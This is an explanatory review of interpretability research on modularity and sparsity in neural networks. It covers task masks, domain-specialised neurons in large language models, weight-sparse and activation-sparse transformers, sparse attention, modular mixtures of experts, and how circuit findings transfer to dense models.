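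Filan and colleagues also designed tasks that should encourage separate modules. In one, a network saw two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. Compared with networks that saw two digits of the same class, these networks were more modular relative to their shuffled versions, but their normalised cuts weren't lower. A very low cut can also be misleading, because a few disconnected neurons can bring it near zero. The researchers retrained the networks where this happened.

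Clusters also depend on what counts as a link. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, linked neurons with similar functions and then looked for the grouping with the highest Q. They measured similarity in two ways, by how neurons respond to inputs and by how they affect the output or the error. Neurons that respond to the same images can have different effects on the output, and the two kinds of measure produced groupings that hardly agreed. There may therefore be no single correct way to divide a network into modules.

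### Masks for individual tasks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for the weights a trained network needs for a particular task. They froze the weights and trained a mask that keeps or removes each one, with a penalty for every weight it keeps. Weights kept for one task but removed for another suggest specialisation.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to calculate a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Both calculations follow the same rule, so one module for addition could do both. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on each sum, then tested the network after removing the weights the mask had kept. The table shows the results for a feedforward network, which received one pair of numbers at a time so that the two sums couldn't interfere.

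| Weights left on | a + b correct | c + d correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those in the mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. The network had therefore learned addition twice, in two mostly separate sets of weights. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in several steps, the weights for the two sums were even more separate. When one network had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on whether the calculations are similar.

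Separate modules make a network easier to explain because they can be studied one at a time, but a network that learns the same rule several times has more modules to study. On a set of maths problems, masks trained on easy examples removed weights that harder examples needed, even though both followed the same rules. In image classifiers, some weights mattered mainly for one class. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, a network often mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

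As with circuits, several different masks may each be enough for the same task. Removing the masked weights and testing what remains is a useful check, but it works well only when the tasks share almost no weights. If two tasks share a small but essential set, removing it breaks both, even if they share no other weights.

### Separate neurons for kinds of reasoning

The most extensive test in large language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They started from evidence that the human brain has separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. They then tested whether language models have similar divisions, using 46 tasks:

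- 8 language tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject
- 20 formal tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code
- 9 physical tasks, such as judging whether an object floats
- 9 social tasks, such as inferring what someone feels or believes

The assignment of tasks to domains is partly a hypothesis, since nobody has tested many of these tasks in brain scanners.

The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. Every problem had two similar versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues used gradient attribution to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference at the last token before the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model.

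The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that means about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random sets of that size from a model with two million neurons would share about two. Even tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, partly because important neurons are concentrated in certain layers.

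To check that the neurons mattered, the researchers disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model did another task. They replaced each neuron's value with the one it had on the other version of the problem. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
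| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant for the social tasks. Formal tasks also make up about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, so they weigh heavily in the overall average. Many of these pairs are very similar tasks, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. If the four domains count equally, the average loss within a domain is 19.1 points, still eight times the loss across domains.

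The size of the effect depends on how the researchers disrupted the neurons. Replacing a neuron's value with its value from the other version of a problem pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. When they instead used average values in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses across domains were 0.6 points in both cases, so the pattern remained but was much weaker for physical reasoning.

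### Could the wording explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so a model might use the same neurons for them without doing the same kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks once by neuron overlap and once by text similarity. They then scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best measure of text similarity scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers accounted for text similarity, although the effect was weakest when they used that measure.

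They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. This suggests that the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern. It is less clear that the ability to reason produces it, because GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a problem, which left little difference for attribution to trace.

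Shared prompt formats could still contribute, because seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Neurons that help a model copy the answer format from these examples would then appear in many physical tasks, even if they have nothing to do with physics.

### What happens with larger groups of neurons

The domains look less separate when the analysis includes more neurons. The overlaps in this table are averages over all six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains counted equally.

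| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5 percent would overlap by only about 2.6 percent. Disrupting the top 5 percent of neurons lowers accuracy within a domain by 43 points, so these neurons clearly matter for the tasks, and many of them also matter in other domains. The most important neurons therefore seem specialised, while many less important neurons are shared.

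Han and colleagues suggest that models develop specialised neurons to prevent different calculations from interfering with one another. Predicting a single word in a detective novel, for example, may require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their argument also implies that the domains have to exchange information, and they measured neither the links between neurons nor the attention heads that move information between tokens.

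### Modules that depend on the method

Some methods find groups of neurons without starting from a list of tasks, but they may impose the separation they report. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted neurons and texts into matching groups. Their algorithm looks for neurons that are especially active on the matching texts, and favours groups of similar size. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it found modules for subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers set the number of modules to 20 instead of ten, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing.

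The algorithm has to put every neuron in exactly one module, so the lack of overlap isn't a finding about the model. It would also return 20 modules for a network with no modular structure. Yu and colleagues tested the modules by using the average activity of each one to predict a text's category. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the predictions were 82 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for a standard clustering method. This shows that the modules contain information about a text's subject, but the researchers didn't switch off a module to see whether the model needed it for that subject.

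In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the modules they found in a model changed its answers. They ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is" through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the strongest sparse autoencoder features at each token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary tokens, the rest formed separate groups, including one for China and one for capital cities.

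Switching off one group and strengthening another could change the model's answer. For example, when the model was asked about China's language, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group made it answer "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

| Task | Changing the country or word | Changing the question | Changing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
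| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for facts about countries are good evidence that the model stores the country and the type of question in parts that can be recombined. The method works much less well for verbs, where the questions included synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. For translations and verbs, the researchers had to combine several groups to represent one word or question.

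Deng and colleagues removed the widely active features because they are hard to interpret, but these features are also the most likely to connect different groups. If a grammar feature links the China group to the capital-city group, removing it can split one connected group into two. Two features may also influence each other strongly without reaching a correlation of 0.9. The groups can be useful for changing the model's answers even if they aren't separate in the full model.

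### Skills that share neurons

If skills had separate neurons, deleting the neurons for unwanted skills should produce a specialised model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this with small networks that had learned two unrelated families of tasks. Each basic task was to determine whether a particular set of three input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A harder task in each family was to do the same for the nine bits in three of these sets combined.

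The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least for one family's harder task, then briefly retrained the network on that task. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could without ruining the chosen task, the network could often still recover some of its ability on the other family's harder task. The amount of sharing varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some, pruning for one task removed the ability to do the other. Training may therefore not reliably find a modular solution even when one exists, but adding a penalty during training can directly encourage one.

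Michaud and colleagues found no clear separation in Llama-3.2-1B either. They tried to turn it into a smaller model for Python code by removing the parts with the least estimated effect on predicting such code. After moderate further training, the smaller model was no better than one made by removing parts at random. If the original model had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, random removal should have done more damage. But the further training could have hidden a difference by letting the remaining neurons take over lost functions.

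This result is compatible with the specialised neurons that Han's group found. Predicting a Python file requires English for the comments, memory for variable names and many other general abilities, whereas the tasks in Han's study isolate a single difference between two prompts. A model could have a few thousand neurons especially important for reading code and still need most of its shared neurons to write a whole file.

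### How much leakage modules can tolerate

Suppose a network has modules that run side by side through 12 layers, and a tenth of the influence in each module leaks into other modules at every layer. Then 0.9¹², or about 28 percent, of the total path weight comes from paths that stay within one module. The table shows how this share depends on leakage and depth, using the absolute value of each path's weight.

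| Influence crossing at each layer | Path weight that never leaves, 12 layers | Path weight that never leaves, 80 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 89% | 45% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.02% | about 10⁻²² percent |

To keep 90 percent of the path weight inside modules, leakage per layer must stay below about 0.9 percent in a 12-layer network and 0.13 percent in an 80-layer one. The requirement is less strict if short paths carry most of the signal. Paths through three components have four edges, so with 10 percent leakage at each edge, 66 percent of their weight would stay inside modules.

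Even perfectly separate modules wouldn't make the paths easy to list. Dividing GPT-2 small into the four closed groups described earlier would still leave about 275 billion paths. Twelve groups, each with one head per layer and its own share of the MLP neurons, would leave about 200 million. To be explainable, the modules would also have to be sparse inside, or simple enough to describe without following each path.

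The image classifiers from 2020 are far from this degree of separation. In the most modular group, trained on images of clothing with dropout, an average of 43 percent of the weight left each cluster. If the leakage was equal across the five sets of weights between layers, about 6 percent of the path weight stayed inside a cluster, compared with 3 percent in the shuffled versions. Connection weights measure influence only roughly, because they don't show which neurons are active, but the gap from the required level is very large.

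None of the language-model studies above measured leakage between modules. The 2.5-point loss across domains in Han and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure it either, because a signal can strongly affect neurons in another domain without changing the final answer. Even the top 0.1 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, spread evenly over its 64 layers, would form about 10⁹³ paths, counting only routes through MLP neurons. If those neurons all lay in 20 layers, they would still form about 10³⁹ paths.

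Researchers could test for modules directly by changing the activity of one domain's neurons and measuring how much the neurons of other domains change in later layers. Han and colleagues propose studying how language neurons pass information to reasoning neurons, which could provide such a measurement. If only a few identifiable signals cross between domains, researchers could explain each domain separately and list those signals, even if the signals have large effects. If thousands of weak signals cross, researchers would have to test their combined effect before treating the domains as separate.

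## Models trained to have few connections

The models in the previous sections were trained only to do well at their tasks, and researchers looked for simplicity afterwards. Researchers can also train a model under a rule that leaves it with few connections, few active units or separate modules. If such a model works well, its task doesn't require a complicated network, though a model trained without the rule might still do the task in a much more complicated way.

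### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and usually lowered the share of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights ended up nonzero.

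This model learns under the restriction, unlike one pruned after training, and a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later training step makes it large enough. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the units at each point in the network to be active. They added a dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights could be used for harder predictions.

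These models are sparse enough that most pairs of neurons have no direct link. Suppose the residual stream has 2,048 channels, and each neuron reads from four of them and writes to four, chosen at random. The number of channels that one neuron writes to and a later neuron reads from then averages 4 × 4 / 2,048, so fewer than 1 percent of such pairs are linked. If each of eight layers has 8,192 neurons, a neuron links to about 64 neurons in each later layer.

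This still leaves about 4 × 10¹⁶ paths through the MLP neurons, compared with 2 × 10³¹ in a dense model of the same size. A person can't list the paths in either model, so the sparse one is easier to explain only if each behaviour uses a tiny part of it.

### Twenty tasks and a pruning method

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different code to add to each.

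For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave good answers. The nodes were single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to a residual stream channel. Each edge was one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one residual stream channel and writes to one therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

The search trains a mask that gives every node a number between −1 and 1, and a node is on if its number is positive. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It fixes each node that is off at its average value over the training data, for every prompt and token. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent on the right answer.

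This is stricter than swapping in values from a matching prompt, because those values can supply whatever the two prompts share. In the task about sets and strings, they would include the variable's name, so a circuit could leave out the part that copies the name.

The circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model active badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

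### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It finishes a string such as the one in `print("hello`, where the tokenizer treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token.

1. The first MLP layer writes to two channels at the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
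2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first channel as its key, so it attends to the opening mark from the end of the string.
3. The head uses the second channel as its value, copies it to the last token, and so raises the score of the matching mark.

The head's query is nearly constant. Suppose the query and key give a score of 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The head then takes 94 percent of its input from the quotation mark. If the second channel is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

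The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the mechanism by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. That would be important for explaining a whole model, because nobody can list everything it does.

The other two circuits they studied by hand are much less isolated.

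| Behaviour | Parts in the explanation | Edges to the rest of the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a quotation mark | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Counting brackets, parts left out of the explanation | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 more |

### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or a nested list with two. An attention head detects every opening bracket and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts a double bracket if this average exceeds a threshold.

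Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. A simple list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.075 tells them apart. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model will probably close it with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list will probably make the model close the list with two brackets.

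Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. The sparse model with nothing switched off made the predicted error on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because the researchers used the explanation to predict failures they hadn't relied on to find it.

The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took one person about a day. They also removed some nodes by hand. In the bracket circuit, for example, they deleted a layer that seemed only to amplify the list-depth signal and strengthened the signal elsewhere to compensate. Many concepts in the harder circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

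### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits. Training also leaves many neurons that never activate.

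When the model's size stays the same, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Doubling the width gives each matrix four times as many positions for the same number of nonzero weights, so more connections are possible, but each channel has fewer actual ones.

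Training models to have few connections hasn't yet kept their circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the size limit and the cost as obstacles in November 2026. Even for the existing small models, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted".

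In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the lead author, posting as leogao (2025), doubts that anyone will train the most advanced models this way. He hopes instead to build a fully explained model about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to learn general principles from it. In a reply to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

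### Circuits that pruning creates

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two people. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

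The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched what the complete models do, and found several ways in which they didn't.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to complete a phrase such as "when Leo went home," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model had any reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes.

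Pruning can create such a behaviour by removing nodes that cancel the effects of others. Suppose that, for male names, one node raises the score of "is" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. The complete model doesn't favour "is", but it will if pruning removes the second node. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find many such combinations.

Even on the real tasks, the circuits could work differently from the complete models. In one model, an attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit left out the nodes that direct this attention, so its head attended equally to all tokens. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded to names and almost nothing else. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the circuit.

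The two-person task shows how this can mislead someone about new cases. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can predict the pronoun from Leo's name or from the opposite of Mia's gender. The researcher pruned a model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, so they had evidently relied on Mia's gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent in the same-gender sentences.

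Normalisation makes this kind of cheating easier. Suppose 100 nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and other nodes add irrelevant values. A circuit with ten of the useful nodes adds only 10, but if the rest of the stream has also shrunk to a tenth, normalisation scales the signal back up to full strength. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They also worked better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

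The researcher points out that these tests show problems with the pruning method and don't settle whether training sparse models is a good idea. The tests also set the switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits but may have made the circuits less faithful. Adversarial ablation would be a stricter test.

The objection affects the bracket explanation less than the sixteenfold difference in circuit size. The bracket explanation predicted errors in the complete model, so pruning alone can't have created it. No such prediction supports the size difference. That difference is probably real, because the same method pruned both the sparse and the dense models, but it may partly measure how small a circuit pruning can construct.

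### What single weights do

One way to avoid these problems is to study individual weights in the complete model without looking for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to write up to 100 short rules, based on those places, for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

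To score a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, and then switched it off only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by only 0.0001 when the weight stays on where the rule applies, the rule recovers 90 percent of the effect. If the loss rises by 0.0009 when the weight stays on everywhere else, the other places recover 10 percent. For a rule to count as good, it had to recover at least 75 percent, the other places could recover at most 25 percent, and the rule could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

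The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a good rule. For the last column, the rule had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text. The story models come from the replication.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably on new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
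| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four language models as rule writers, and the sparse models did better with all four, although the choice of writer could change the percentages by about 30 points. In the Python model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

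Part of the difference arises because a neuron in a dense model has hundreds or thousands of input weights, so each one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure and describe. A dense model could still have a simple description in terms of some other unit. Even in the best sparse model, 85 percent of nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. They mostly depend on a word and its immediate neighbours, so a weight that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation would probably fail the test.

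### Few active neurons

Limiting the number of active neurons removes paths more directly than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal for each token. Within one token's stream, this leaves at most 9⁵, or 59,049, paths through the MLP neurons, counting those that skip layers. If all the neurons were active, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁹.

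The neurons are also easier to describe. In a standard test, a language model writes a description of a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict whether other texts activate the neuron. Random guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same prediction error and 0.67 for one with the same number of neurons.

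For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95 percent of that probability. It includes neurons for the last few words, for a character who is hungry, and for verbs. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reached the same level, and the median circuit had 12. Korznikov and colleagues selected the neurons in each circuit for a single prompt and set the others to zero, so these circuits could have some of the same faults as the pruned ones above.

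They also trained 35 versions of the model to measure the penalty for sparsity. According to the formula that best fitted the results, an MLP with 8 active neurons must be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same prediction error. This penalty is far smaller than the one for making the weights sparse, but the result comes from very small models and very simple text.

Korznikov and colleagues know which neurons the model uses, so they could also test methods for finding features. They gave a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder the correct number of total and active features, then compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction each method found. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This supports using transcoders for attribution graphs, but even under ideal conditions the transcoder recovered the neurons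 only approximately.

### Sparse attention in existing models

The methods above train new models from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo further until their attention heads attended to very few tokens.

They added a gate between every pair of tokens in every head. The query and key that set the strength of attention also set the probability that the gate is open. If their match score is 5, the gate opens with a probability of 99 percent, and if it is −5, with less than 1 percent. A closed gate passes on nothing, whereas ordinary attention always passes on a little. Training penalises open gates but relaxes the penalty whenever the model's loss rises above a chosen limit.

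| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

GPT-2, trained on texts of 64 tokens, has fewer than ten links per head for a whole text. OLMo's scores on a set of standard tests stayed close to its original scores.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated series of letters, accounting for 90 percent of the original model's preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original and 9 in the sparse version. Sixty-one heads in 12 layers can form up to 2.5 billion paths, while nine can form at most 512, again leaving out the MLP layers. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links between tokens.

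Attribution graphs became easier to read for the same reason. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than 40 heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small" in the original GPT-2, compared with five in the sparse version.

Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the original attention was redundant. They show that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without it, but the further training also changed the model's weights. The nine heads may now do work that was previously spread across 61, in which case the simple circuit exists only in the new model. The MLP layers are also as dense as before, so this method removes paths between tokens but leaves those within each token's stream.

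### Experts that form modules

Training can also encourage modules. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Experts often specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation rather than in subjects, so a text about medicine uses most of them.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed this by adding one rule. Their model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. During training, the router first selects a pool of experts that suit the document's tokens best on average, then selects experts for each token only from that pool. The pool's size varies at random from document to document. The documents aren't labeled by subject, but tokens in the same document usually share one.

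After training on a trillion tokens, they kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the model on questions about it.

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by an ordinary mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 of 128 | about 1 | about 10 |
| 16 of 128 | about 3 | about 15 |

Five example questions were enough to choose the experts. With all its experts in use, EMO scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on a general knowledge test (42.8 against 42.4 percent) and slightly lower on the other four sets of tests, including school maths (12.0 against 13.9 percent). When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health, politics and film reviews, while the ordinary model's groups matched types of word.

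These are modules in the sense that some subjects use them and others don't. The results for the ordinary model suggest that training doesn't reliably produce such modules unless something in the training encourages them, even in an architecture made of separable parts. But EMO's modules aren't self-contained, since all subjects share the same attention heads and one expert that is always active. The researchers also didn't measure how strongly different groups of experts affect one another.

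The effect on the number of paths is also limited. In a model with 16 such layers, going from 128 experts to 32 would reduce the number of paths through experts by a factor of about 3 billion. But 2 × 10²⁴ paths would remain, and each expert is a network with many neurons.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Researchers designed all these models to be simpler than ordinary ones in some respect. To learn about an ordinary model from them, researchers need evidence that both work in the same way.

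Gao and colleagues have some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. Their sparse and dense models predicted the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random weights. Both kinds of model also made the error on long lists. But two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

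Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of the same transformer to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared their circuits. In the main comparison, 75 percent of the sparse version's weights were zero. Sheng and Fu grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each. The overlap score was 0.163, which corresponds to about three shared groups out of ten. Choosing groups at random, weighted by their scores, gave 0.155.

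The heads at first seemed to agree much better, with a score of 0.666, meaning that about eight out of ten matched. But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by choosing heads in numerical order in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the agreement score fell to 0.028.

So the sparse model's circuit did not show which parts the dense model used. The two models could still follow the same steps with different parts, since a calculation done by one head in one model may be done by a different head in the other. In one matched example, Sheng and Fu found the same broad sequence in both models, in which attention selects and copies information from an earlier token and MLP layers then raise the score of the right step.

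Korznikov and colleagues studied the relationship between sparse and dense neurons more closely by training a layer of 1,024 ordinary, dense neurons to reproduce the output of their layer of 8,192 sparse ones. The copy was fairly accurate. Most of each sparse neuron's activity corresponded to about 20 dense neurons, while most of each dense neuron's activity corresponded to about 150 sparse ones, which often had unrelated meanings. For example, one dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time.

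This shows that a dense layer can carry out a calculation that has a simple, sparse description even when its neurons look too mixed to interpret. It doesn't show that the layers of ordinary language models have such a description, because the researchers knew in advance that this layer had one.

The most direct approach is to train a sparse model to match a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues connected two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, with "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and MLP layer. During training, they also ran computations that began in one model and finished in the other, and penalised differences between the resulting predictions and the dense model's.

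They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. Changing the channel for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second task, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which need a colon, from lines such as "return True", which don't. This also moved the dense model towards the predicted answer, but less strongly.

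These results suggest that the dense models represent the same information in a form the bridges can translate, but they don't show that the dense models calculate it through the same few connections. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. To save computing power, they propose training bridged models only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception.

Pruning a dense model doesn't seem to be a substitute for training it to have few connections. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained image model made its circuits slightly larger at the same accuracy, once the scaling in its normalisation layers was fixed.

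An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the dense model and rewrite its matrices. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a matrix as the product of two sparse ones, so that each unit between them reads from a few channels and writes to a few. They replaced single MLP matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. When the replacements were equally accurate, their circuits generally needed fewer connections than those made with transcoders. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the small errors added up, and they had to retrain the remaining weights to correct them.

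## Splitting a model's weights into parts that can be switched off

Researchers can also look for simple parts in a dense model's weights, without training a sparse model or a substitute for its MLP layers. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into pieces that add up to it, and predicts which pieces matter for each token. It tests this prediction by switching off the other pieces in many combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

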